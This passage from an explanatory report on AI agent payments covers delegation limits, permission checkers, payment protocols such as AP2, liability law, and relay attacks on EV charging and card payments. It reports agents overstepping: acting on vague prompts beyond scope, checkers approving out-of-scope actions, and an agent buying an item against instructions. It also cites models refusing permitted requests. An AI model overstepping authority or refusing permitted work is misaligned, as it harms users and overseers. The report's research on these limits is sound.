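Recent protocols differ in how much of this they cover. Each AIP token carries a budget that limits spending only for that token. AIP's verifier doesn't add up spending, and Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, has cumulative budgets and limits on the number of payments, according to *ActWithin* (2026). AP2 also restricts an agent from creating overlapping mandates, which are signed records of what it may buy. But its current rule for listed items doesn't by itself divide one mandate among several checkouts,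 which the room and the train ticket would need.

Other designs treat a budget as something a program can move but not copy. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, uses a programming language that enforces this rule within one program. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative allowance. *TrustBound* (2026) is stricter about unused money. If a sub-agent claims $300 of a $500 travel budget and then stops, the $300 stays reserved because the sub-agent may already have spent some of it.

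The issuer's live approval of a card payment also works as a shared counter, but it enforces the guest's credit limit, not the €300.

### "Book something reasonable near the station"

All these mechanisms need exact limits, which people rarely give. A guest who asks an agent to "book something reasonable near the station" hasn't given a price or a distance, and the city may have two stations. A program could enforce "one private room for one night, at most €140 including tax, within 800 meters of the central station, with free cancellation", but the guest hasn't chosen any of those numbers.

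Agents tend to fill such gaps by guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 versions of each of 69 software-maintenance tasks, varying how clearly the prompt stated the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of agent and model worked on the 2,208 prompts without asking for approval, and a program compared the results with a fixed answer. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Signs that a mistake would do more damage made little difference to whether they acted.

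The resulting errors are easy to miss because the task still appears complete. The guest would still get a room, but perhaps not one they consider reasonable. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving a task's constraints vague or unstated lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but it lowered compliance with those constraints by 73 percentage points.

A second model that checks each action doesn't solve the problem if it is given the same vague request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had retrieved. Stronger models didn't reliably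 help. With a stronger model, one product approved far fewer of these actions, but only because the model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved between 8% and 26% of the same 132 actions, compared with between 67% and 92% before. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the rules included, no agent proposed anything out of scope. But the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user would have to know them and write them down.

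Models also make mistakes when they write the permissions themselves. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* gave models 120 tasks and asked which files an agent would need to read, change or run. The models often left out necessary permissions while granting unnecessary ones, and more reasoning didn't fix this. Results improved when a model first listed everything the task might need and then reviewed each entry.

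A different method turns the task description into code that specifies each permitted operation and its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tested this method on 100 tasks, and it blocked all 634 attempted calls that weren't part of them. It works best when the description already contains the details, rather than a vague phrase like "something reasonable". The paper found that 71 of the original descriptions contained the details.

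The assistant could instead ask the guest for the missing limits. An agent trained to do so in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. The guest could then approve a description of the resulting rule that matches what the software will enforce. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends that the credential's issuer write this description, because a prompt injection could control one written by the agent.

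### Approving each step or setting limits in advance

Requiring a person to approve each step is less safe than it seems, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

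Anthropic published these figures to support making its checker the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The 89% is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. A destructive command can look dangerous on its own, but deleting a colleague's file looks routine unless the checker takes into account that the user meant only their own files.

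Some users turn off approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval.

Rules set in advance avoid repeated prompts only if people use them to make decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second decided only on those that a model referred to them. A third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

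| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model referred some actions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Its members saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but approved more of the unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

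The rules were also much coarser than the hotel's €300 cap. The spending category covered an airport ride the task required and a $25 lounge pass it didn't. No rule could allow the ride and forbid the pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice. The study is therefore evidence against broad categories, but it doesn't count against limits on amounts and recipients.

People may review more carefully when they see a whole plan. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of single actions, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. For the booking, the guest could approve one precise rule at the start, and the assistant would ask again only before exceeding it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, proposes this for payments. The agent acts alone within its limits,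 and a person must approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee or a higher amount. The paper reports no tests of how carefully people would review these requests.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Ordinary software can enforce a price cap, a list of payees, an expiry time, a maximum number of bookings and a ban on further delegation, whatever the model decides. But it needs reliable facts. TrustBound takes the price from the shop's authenticated checkout, so an agent can't present a $200 purchase as a $1 one. Software can also enforce a requirement that a hotel be "within 800 meters" if it gets the hotel's location from a map service instead of the agent.

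The check must also run where the agent can't bypass it. If the hotel's system has no field for the €300 cap, the agent operator's software or a payment service has to apply it. Blackburn and colleagues would let the agent only propose a payment, and would have separate software reserve the money and issue a credential for that one transaction.

The model still chooses among the options and tools that the limits permit. A €300 cap rules out a €450 suite, but the agent can still book a €299 room when a €120 room nearby would do. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a study in which eleven models often chose a more powerful tool than the task needed, especially after a failure. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) used training to reduce such errors in a small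 model from 4.56% to 0.79%.

Models left to judge every limit themselves also fail to do some of the work they should do. In *SudoBench* (2026), models given information about who had authorized what passed about 91% of the tests in which they should refuse a request, but only 54% to 58% of those in which they should carry it out.

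## Proof of consent and who bears the loss

If a guest disputes a charge, the hotel will want a record showing that the guest agreed to it. Such a record might support any of four claims:

- the guest approved this purchase;
- the guest set these limits;
- the assistant stayed within them;
- the guest wanted the result.

Suppose the guest asks for a room for one night, for at most €300, within 800 meters of the central station. The assistant finds one for €180, and the guest approves it on a screen that shows the hotel, the date and the price. But the guest's train arrives at 11:15 p.m., and the reception desk closes at 10. The assistant kept to the guest's limits and the guest approved the purchase, yet the guest has paid for a room they cannot enter. Checking the signatures on the record would not reveal the problem, because the record never included the arrival time.

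TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* repeats a similar case from lawyers at Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but the connection leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* describes version 0.2, which uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, payee and payment method. It goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network, and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the guest's card.

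AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent drafts the mandates, but the guest approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. If the guest is present, a booking runs as follows:

1. The assistant chooses a room, and the hotel signs a checkout that states the room, date and price.
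2. The assistant drafts both mandates and includes a hash of the signed checkout in each.
3. The trusted surface shows the details to the guest, who confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint. The surface then signs both mandates.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks that the hash matches its checkout and starts the payment.
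6. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate contains the same hash. The processor and the hotel each return a signed receipt.

In a toy version, the hash is the remainder after division by 97. If 18,012 stands for a €180 room on the 12th, the hash is 67, and both mandates contain it. If the hotel raised the price to €195 after the guest had signed, the number would become 19,512 and its hash 15, so the mandates would no longer match the checkout.

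The card network receives the hash but not the booking details. It could discover them by hashing every room the hotel offers until one matches. AP2 therefore requires the hotel to use a signature method that includes a random number, which makes such guessing impractical.

A guest who won't be present for the purchase approves limits instead. The trusted surface signs "open" mandates that contain those limits and the assistant's public key. When the assistant finds a room, it signs "closed" mandates for that booking with its own key and presents both versions. Hashes connect the records:

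| Record | Who signs it | What it contains a hash of |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Hotel | None required |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Trusted surface, for the guest | None required |
| Open Payment Mandate | Trusted surface, for the guest | Open Checkout Mandate |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Trusted surface if the guest is present, otherwise the assistant | Checkout, and the open Checkout Mandate if there is one |
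| Closed Payment Mandate | Trusted surface if the guest is present, otherwise the assistant | Checkout, and the open Payment Mandate if there is one |
| Checkout Receipt | Hotel | Closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Closed Payment Mandate |

When the guest is present, the records support the claim that the guest approved this purchase. Otherwise, they support only the claims that the guest set certain limits and that the purchase met them.

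The signature on a mandate may not come from a key the guest controls. In one of AP2's trust models, a bank or other issuer gives the guest a credential whose key signs the mandates. In the other, the agent operator signs them with its own key after obtaining the guest's consent. The hotel then has only the operator's claim that the guest agreed, and in a dispute the guest may blame that same operator.

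AP2's built-in limits cover merchants, specific items, amounts, payment methods, dates and repeated payments, but they can't express "near the station" or "check-in after 11 p.m." Developers can define new limits. A merchant that doesn't recognize one must treat it as failed, and can then ask the guest for direct approval. This rule is safer than the approach in Sharif's draft, where older software ignores the agent certificate extension.

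The documentation also defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example of a maximum. A program that followed the definition would read this as about one dollar.

### How the other protocols compare

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is narrower. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its web request, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. The request can also show whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and it can carry payment data. Visa uses "agent intent" to mean an indication that a trusted agent is trying to look at or buy a specific product, not the user's signed statement of what the agent may buy.

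Visa also gives information to the bank that issued the card. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes payment tokens tied to one authorized agent, and separate identifiers that let banks apply different risk rules to agent purchases.

Mastercard's Agent Pay likewise uses special payment tokens for agents. *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes it together with Verifiable Intent, a format for evidence of what the user approved, which Mastercard developed with Google. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits, and can show the merchant and the issuer different parts of the record. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's technology chief, calls AP2 the coordination layer and Verifiable Intent the evidence layer.

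The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets a customer buy from a shop without leaving ChatGPT. The payment token has a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry time. The shop relies largely on the platform's assurance that the customer confirmed the purchase.

| Protocol | Who checks the evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Merchant | An approved agent sent this request |
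| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Merchant, card network and issuer | The user approved these limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Merchant's payment processor | The payment fits the allowance for this checkout |
| AP2 | Merchant, credential provider, card network and payment processor | The user approved this purchase, or set limits that it meets |

These protocols can work together, because a merchant may want to recognize the agent before looking at a mandate. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. It also set up a working group on how agents authenticate themselves and act for users.

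Griffin and colleagues report that Visa and Mastercard have processed agent payments in production since December 2025. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from participating merchants' websites across Europe. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* counts more than 30 participating card issuers and four merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. These figures don't show how many purchases agents make or how often customers dispute them.

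### Chargebacks and the liability shift

A chargeback reverses a card payment after a dispute. The details vary by card scheme, but a typical case runs as follows:

1. The guest tells the issuer what is wrong with the charge.
2. The issuer chooses a reason from the scheme's list, such as fraud or a service the merchant never provided. It usually gives the guest a provisional refund.
3. The acquirer recovers the money from the hotel.
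4. The hotel accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a booking confirmation.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the scheme decides.

A merchant who loses a dispute may have to pay a penalty on top of losing the sale, as one small-business owner complained in a 2023 press release from Visa.

In a liability shift, a card scheme changes its rules so that a loss falls on the party that hasn't adopted a safer method. Before October 2015, US issuers generally bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. After that date, the merchant's side paid if a criminal copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a terminal that couldn't read chips. If the original card had no chip, the issuer still paid.

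This gave each side a reason to upgrade without waiting for the other. Issuers could avoid losses by sending out chip cards. Each new chip card increased the risk for merchants with old terminals, because the merchant's side would bear the loss if somebody copied that card's stripe. The sharp rise in US chip payments that Gerdes and colleagues measured came just after the change, which is consistent with the incentive working, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of other reasons to upgrade.

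Online merchants have a similar incentive to use 3-D Secure, a system that lets the card issuer check the customer's identity during checkout. If the check succeeds, fraud losses generally move from the merchant to the issuer. EU law also requires a merchant or acquirer that fails to accept strong customer authentication to compensate the issuer for the resulting loss.

Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that EMVCo has set up a task force on agent payments but that no liability shift exists yet. Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, considers fraud reasonably well covered. If the agent authenticates properly and has a valid payment token, the issuer generally bears the fraud risk, as with other authenticated token payments. A hotel that also checks mandates gains evidence, but no general rule shifts the remaining losses to anyone else. It therefore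 has less reason to invest in those checks than shops had to buy chip terminals.

Existing card rules also classify payments in a way that doesn't suit agents. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that card schemes distinguish payments the cardholder makes in person or online from payments the merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. When an agent buys something for an absent cardholder, the payment fits neither category, because the cardholder isn't there to make it and the merchant doesn't initiate it.

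### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Visa added rules for agent payments on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). According to TinyFish, the rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". They also require defined payment instructions and identity verification, and order confirmations must be kept for 120 days.

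Scheme rules can't remove rights that consumers have by law. Payment law mainly protects customers against unauthorized payments, and the definition varies:

| Law | When a payment is unauthorized | Usual limit on the customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| US, credit cards | Someone without actual, implied or apparent authority used the card, and the cardholder received no benefit | $50 |
| US, debit cards | Someone without actual authority made the payment, and the customer received no benefit | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, more after that |
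| EU | The customer didn't consent in the form agreed with the bank | €50, but no limit for fraud or gross negligence |
| UK | The same test as in the EU | £35, with the same exceptions |

An assistant might book a €450 suite despite the guest's €300 limit. In the US, a guest who gave the assistant a credit card may have given it apparent authority, meaning that the hotel could reasonably believe the assistant had permission. US debit card rules could also make the charge hard to dispute, because they don't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it. The exception is when the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Both the credit and debit card rules refer to a "person", which leaves open whether software counts as the guest's tool or its actions belong to the agent operator.

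The guest has a stronger case in the EU and the UK. The bank must show that the guest authorized the payment, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. If the guest and the bank had agreed that signed limits would count as consent, a €450 charge would exceed what the guest consented to. The bank would probably have to refund it, and the scheme's rules would determine whether it could recover the money from the hotel.

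EU rules also generally require a customer's authentication for an online payment to cover a specific amount and payee. A guest who signs limits in advance may not know the amount or the payee.

The €180 charge for the room with the closed reception desk is harder to dispute. The guest approved it, so payment law treats it as authorized. EU and UK law allows refunds of some authorized card payments if the customer didn't agree to an exact amount and the final charge was unreasonably high. But this guest saw the price, and the problem is the check-in time.

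Consumer law offers little help either. Online shoppers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel within 14 days, but this right excludes hotel bookings for specific dates. If the price was between £100 and £30,000, a British guest who paid by credit card can hold the card company jointly liable, but only for a breach of contract by the hotel. If the booking page clearly stated the reception hours, the guest will probably bear the loss unless the hotel's cancellation policy or the agent operator's terms provide a refund.

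The result could be different if the hotel's own chatbot had told the assistant that reception was open all night. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The agent operator might be liable if it broke its contract with the guest, but its terms may limit what it owes. The EU's new product liability rules apply to software placed on the market after December 8, 2026. They provide compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, so they wouldn't cover the cost of an unusable room.

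Griffin and colleagues argue that existing law can assign responsibility for agents' actions and that the main problem is proving who gave them authority. Blycha and colleagues see a larger gap. They say that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether someone validly granted the authority. When a booking has an identified guest and operator, ordinary contract and payment law offers a starting point, so better evidence of authority would help a good deal. It would help less if several companies' agents contributed to a mistake and no contract covered how the companies should share the loss.

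### Records that don't settle disputes

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's operator has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. According to the headline, AP2's records are "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

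A merchant that follows AP2 must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before it completes an order. If the user never approved a purchase or a set of limits for one, the agent shouldn't have a mandate to present. The agent could still make an unapproved purchase at a shop that accepts a saved card or an old access token without a mandate.

The criticism is stronger in the hotel room case, where every signature is valid. AP2 specifies how to check the hashes and receipts in a dispute. After those checks, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute, how long to keep the records or how to retrieve them. The credential provider and the card network hold the Payment Mandate, but the merchant or the agent holds the record of what the agent bought, and AP2 has no automatic way for an issuer to obtain that record.

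AP2's documentation describes the protocol as supplying evidence that a card network can use to decide who is responsible. But according to TinyFish, the networks' public dispute guides have no reason code for agent purchases and no field for the contents of a mandate. Visa's April rules preserve a record of what the merchant processed, but not of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

Visa also announced in 2026 that it had expanded a tool that lets merchants send evidence to banks. The tool compares a disputed purchase with the customer's earlier ones, using details such as the device and internet address. It may work less well for agents, whose requests can come from the operator's servers instead of the customer's phone.

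In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user has delegated authority to an agent. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final purchase across different companies' systems.

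## When a valid credential authorizes the wrong action

Good records help people sort out a bad purchase afterward. Preventing one depends partly on what each signature covers, because an attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to use a genuine one in the wrong place.

### Holder, recipient and transaction

Binding ties a proof to one holder, one recipient and one transaction, so that it is useless elsewhere. For a hotel booking, the three ties could work like this:

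| Tied to | How | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The assistant must sign with its private key whenever it presents the token | A thief uses a stolen token |
| Recipient | The signed data name the hotel | Another site passes the proof on to the hotel |
| Transaction | The signed data include the room, the price and a number that works only once | Someone uses the proof twice, or for a more expensive room |

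A random challenge stops replay, in which an attacker reuses an old proof, but not relay, in which the attacker forwards a fresh proof while the real exchange is still going on. Suppose the assistant visits a dishonest price-comparison site, which asks it to sign a random number. The site has just contacted the hotel in the assistant's name, and the number is the hotel's challenge. The assistant signs it, the site passes the signature on, and the hotel mistakes the site for the assistant. If the assistant had signed the number together with the name of the site it was visiting, the hotel would have seen a name other than its own. Web Bot Auth includes the site's name in the signature for this reason.

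Autocharge, the simpler rival to Plug and Charge, doesn't even stop replay, because it recognizes a car by a fixed identifier. *HotWire* (2026) tested attacks on production cars and several public charging networks. With a copied identifier, the researchers started a real charging session in 3.2 seconds, and the network billed the victim. None of the seven networks in *HotWire* had fraud detection that caught this. Several vendors have responded with firmware updates and extra authentication.

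### The Plug and Charge relay

With Plug and Charge, a copied identifier isn't enough, because the car must sign a new challenge in each session. Löw and colleagues got around this with a relay:

1. The attacker connects their own car to a real charging station and a fake station to the victim's parked car.
2. The victim's car sends its contract certificate to the fake station. The attacker's car presents that certificate to the real station as its own.
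3. The real station sends a challenge, which the attacker forwards to the victim's car.
4. The victim's car signs the challenge. The attacker returns the signature to the real station, which charges the attacker's car on the victim's contract.

The relay works because the car signs only random bytes, so its signature is valid at any station. TLS should keep the victim's car from talking to a fake station, but the car can't tell whether a certificate belongs to the station it is plugged into. A web browser can compare the name in a site's certificate with the address the user asked for, but a car has no such address. An attacker who compromises even the least secure station and gets its certificate and private key can therefore impersonate any other, including those of other operators and in other countries.

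Löw and colleagues ran the attack first in software and then on hardware. Their own charging station served as the real one, a simulator stood in for the victim's car, and two powerline modems acted as the attacker's car and the fake station. They made their own certificates, so they didn't have to extract a key from a public station, and they didn't attack a production car. The programs for the attacker's car and the fake station ran on one machine, but Löw and colleagues expect the relay to work over a mobile network too, because a round trip there typically takes well under 100 milliseconds and ISO 15118 allows two seconds for a reply.

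A real attacker would need a working station certificate, its key, and access to the victim's charge port. Under ISO 15118-20, the attacker's car must also present a valid vehicle certificate. Station certificates may not be hard to steal. Alpitronic, the largest maker of fast chargers in Europe, shipped some chargers with default credentials for the administrative interface, although nobody has publicly shown that this exposes the keys.

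### Naming the station in the signature

The most direct fix is for the car to sign the station's identifier along with the challenge. Suppose the real station is number 12, its challenge is 8841, and the attacker is using a certificate from station 47. The victim's car signs "8841, station 47". Station 12 accepts only a signature on "8841, station 12", so it rejects this one. The attacker can't produce the right signature without the victim's private key.

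Löw and colleagues also propose a version that doesn't change the message format. The station would put its country and operator codes into 5 of the challenge's 16 bytes and fill the other 11 with random data. An updated car would compare the codes with those in the station's certificate and end the session if they differed. They call this backward compatible, and older cars would work as before. But an updated car would have to refuse Plug and Charge at every station that still sends fully random challenges. The codes also identify only the operator, so a certificate stolen from one station would still work for a relay to another station run by the same operator.

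Another proposal is to put a station's coordinates in its certificate, so a car can compare them with its own position. A stolen certificate would then work only near the station it came from. Löw and colleagues also propose requiring cars to check whether a station's certificate has been revoked.

There is no sign that anyone has adopted these repairs. Löw and colleagues told CharIN and several major charger manufacturers about the attack before publishing it. The manufacturers acknowledged the report but saw no need for immediate action. In a September blog post, *Attacker charges, someone else pays*, Laskov (2026) described the attack as "so far, unmitigated". The limited use of Plug and Charge keeps the immediate risk low, but it also gives manufacturers less reason to make changes now, when few drivers would be affected.

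### EVExchange

An earlier attack relayed traffic without using a stolen certificate. In *EVExchange*, Conti, Donadel and colleagues (2022) hid a device at each of two neighboring stations to swap all the traffic between them. The victim's car was plugged into station A but communicated with station B, while the attacker's car was plugged into B but communicated with A. Once the victim had walked away, the attacker told their own car to stop charging. That command reached station A and cut off the victim's car. Station B went on charging the attacker's car and billed the victim.

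| | EVExchange | Löw and colleagues' relay |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker forwards | All traffic, still encrypted | The contract certificate, challenge and signature |
| Where the cars are | At the same charging site | Anywhere with a network connection |
| What the attacker needs | Devices hidden at two real stations | A fake station and a stolen certificate |
| Whether naming the station in the signature helps | No | Yes |

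Naming the station in the signed message doesn't help against EVExchange because the victim's car receives station B's genuine certificate. The car would sign a message naming B, and B would accept the signature. Adding coordinates would help little because the two stations are side by side.

Conti and colleagues instead propose distance bounding, in which the car and station exchange quick messages and time the replies to detect the delay that a relay adds. The method detected every relay attempt in their emulated network and on a set of small computers. Löw and colleagues doubt that it would be as reliable in practice, because real controllers differ in speed and electrical noise affects the cable. They also point out that cars report their battery voltage throughout a fast-charging session, so EVExchange can go unnoticed there only if the two cars' voltages match.

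### Two unprotected messages in card payments

Card payments have had similar faults, but there the missing data concerned how the cardholder had been verified. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed how a thief could use a stolen chip card without its PIN. In British shops at the time, the terminal sent the PIN to the card, and the card reported whether it was correct. No signature or MAC protected this reply, so a device between the card and the terminal could hold back the PIN and tell the terminal that it was correct.

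The cryptogram didn't expose the trick, because each party had only part of the story:

| Party | What its data showed | What that seemed to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | A reply that the PIN was correct | The card had checked the PIN |
| Card | No request to check a PIN | The shop was using a signature, or no check |
| Issuer | No failed check, and no PIN check by the card | The terminal couldn't accept PINs |

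The terminal's report was designed mainly to list failures, so a report with none could mean either a correct PIN or no PIN. The card and the terminal could therefore accept the same data while recording different events. Stronger card authentication wouldn't have stopped the attack, which used the genuine card and didn't alter its signature or cryptogram.

Murdoch and colleagues carried out the attack with several cards on live terminals at three merchants. One receipt read "Verified by PIN" after they had entered the wrong PIN. Banks had been using such records to refuse refunds, arguing that a customer whose PIN was used must have been careless. In one dispute, the customer got the merchant's receipts, which included the terminal's report. Murdoch and colleagues decoded it and found that no PIN had been used, and the customer then got a refund. Few customers could get such evidence, because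 receipts rarely included that report.

Criminals soon used the same method. In *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) examined forged cards from a set of about 40 that surfaced in 2011. Each card contained a chip from a stolen card and a second chip that answered the PIN request. Basin and colleagues put the resulting fraud in France and Belgium at about €600,000.

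Murdoch and colleagues suggested that the card request the terminal's record of the verification method and include it in the cryptogram, so that the issuer could spot the contradiction. According to Finextra's *Researchers reveal chip and PIN hack*, EMVCo said it had fixed the vulnerabilities behind the fraud. In Softpedia's *X-Ray scans were needed to detect the forged credit cards*, the forensic researchers attribute the fix to a new authentication mode and protections in the card network. Basin and colleagues later found that the attack could still work on old cards that have neither public-key cryptography nor online PIN checks. Sending the PIN to the issuer, as in the earlier restaurant payment, avoids the problem.

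In their formal analysis, Basin and colleagues found another unprotected message in Visa's contactless system. A field in the card's reply tells the terminal whether a phone has already verified its owner. In Visa's usual mode for online approval, neither the card's signature nor its cryptogram covers that field. An attacker relaying messages between a stolen card and a terminal can change it, and the terminal then skips the PIN. The researchers used their own cards to confirm this in real shops, including a payment of about $190 at a staffed checkout. The attacker holds up a phone, so the cashier sees what looks like an ordinary phone payment.

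Mastercard's cryptogram covers the equivalent data, so the same change would make the issuer decline the payment. For Visa, Basin and colleagues proposed that terminals always request and check a card signature that includes the field, even when the issuer approves the payment online. Their model confirmed that this works, and it needs only a software update to terminals, but none of the more than ten live terminals they tried used that mode. In April 2025, Hofmeier and colleagues still listed the field as unprotected in payments without the signature. They also found that Visa's cryptogram covers no merchant details, so the issuer relies on the acquirer to say who should be paid. The missing station name in Plug and Charge leaves the same gap.

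One repair did go into use, after a follow-up attack in which the researchers got terminals to treat a Mastercard as a Visa card and then skipped the PIN in the same way. Mastercard had its network check that the card number matches the brand the terminal has selected, and tests showed that this stopped the attack. But the message that selects the brand remained unprotected, and researchers later used it to make terminals treat Maestro cards as Mastercards. Hofmeier and colleagues describe a cycle in which the industry blocks each attack but leaves the underlying gap open.

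### Tying tokens to a key

Bearer tokens aren't tied to a holder, but an OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) adds this tie:

1. The assistant creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of that key in the token.
3. With each request, the assistant sends a short signed statement that contains the request's web address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
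4. The hotel checks that the signature matches the key in the token and that the statement fits the request.

A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the private key. A thief who also copies the signed statement can't use it at another address, and the hotel can reject a second use by recording the statement's unique number. But the statement doesn't cover the contents of the request, so if the hotel's system uses one web address for all bookings, the same statement would be valid for a €180 room or a €450 suite. Covering the price requires a signature on the booking itself, as in a mandate.

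Audience restriction, set in the token's "aud" field, protects against a dishonest recipient, such as the room-search tool in the earlier example. It doesn't stop a thief from using the token at the intended service, so it works best with DPoP.

In September 2026, NIST finalized guidelines on preventing the misuse of tokens (NIST, 2026). The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, was aimed at government agencies and cloud providers. In its summary of the draft, KPMG said that organizations should review their audience restrictions and that separate guidance on AI agents would follow.

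### Using a payment mandate twice

An agent can replay its own credential even when no attacker is involved. The assistant may send the same mandate again if the hotel's reply is slow, or two copies of the assistant may send it at once. Developers also log requests to find faults, and anyone who can read the logs could resend a mandate from them.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay simulated these problems for AP2 in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). They put a verifier in front of a mock merchant and sent it many requests at once. Besides checking the signature and expiry time, the verifier could compare a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the one in the signed mandate. It could also record a one-time number from each mandate and reject any number it had already recorded.

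| Checks | Same mandate again, same merchant and task | Same mandate, different merchant or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the hash of the context | Accepted | Rejected |
| With the one-time number | Rejected | Accepted |
| With both | Rejected | Rejected |

In a test with 5,000 requests, the basic verifier stopped 0% of the attacks, and the one with both checks stopped 100% without rejecting valid requests. The design makes these results almost inevitable, because a verifier that doesn't check for repeated numbers can't detect them. The basic verifier is also a poor stand-in for the current AP2. According to *ActWithin*, a Payment Mandate is tied to the payee, amount, payment method and checkout, which should expose its use at another merchant. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis from August, requires each verifier to do its own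 checks and accept a closed mandate only once. The 0% result therefore applies to software that skips these steps.

The measurements of time and memory are more useful. At 10,000 requests per second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, of which 2.5 went to checking the signature, which any verifier has to do. The stored numbers took up about 12 MB, but the test ran for only ten seconds, so the verifier held at most about 100,000 of them. If it kept numbers for 60 seconds, as Lan and colleagues recommend, it would hold up to 600,000, or about 72 MB at the same size per number, which is still small for a payment company.

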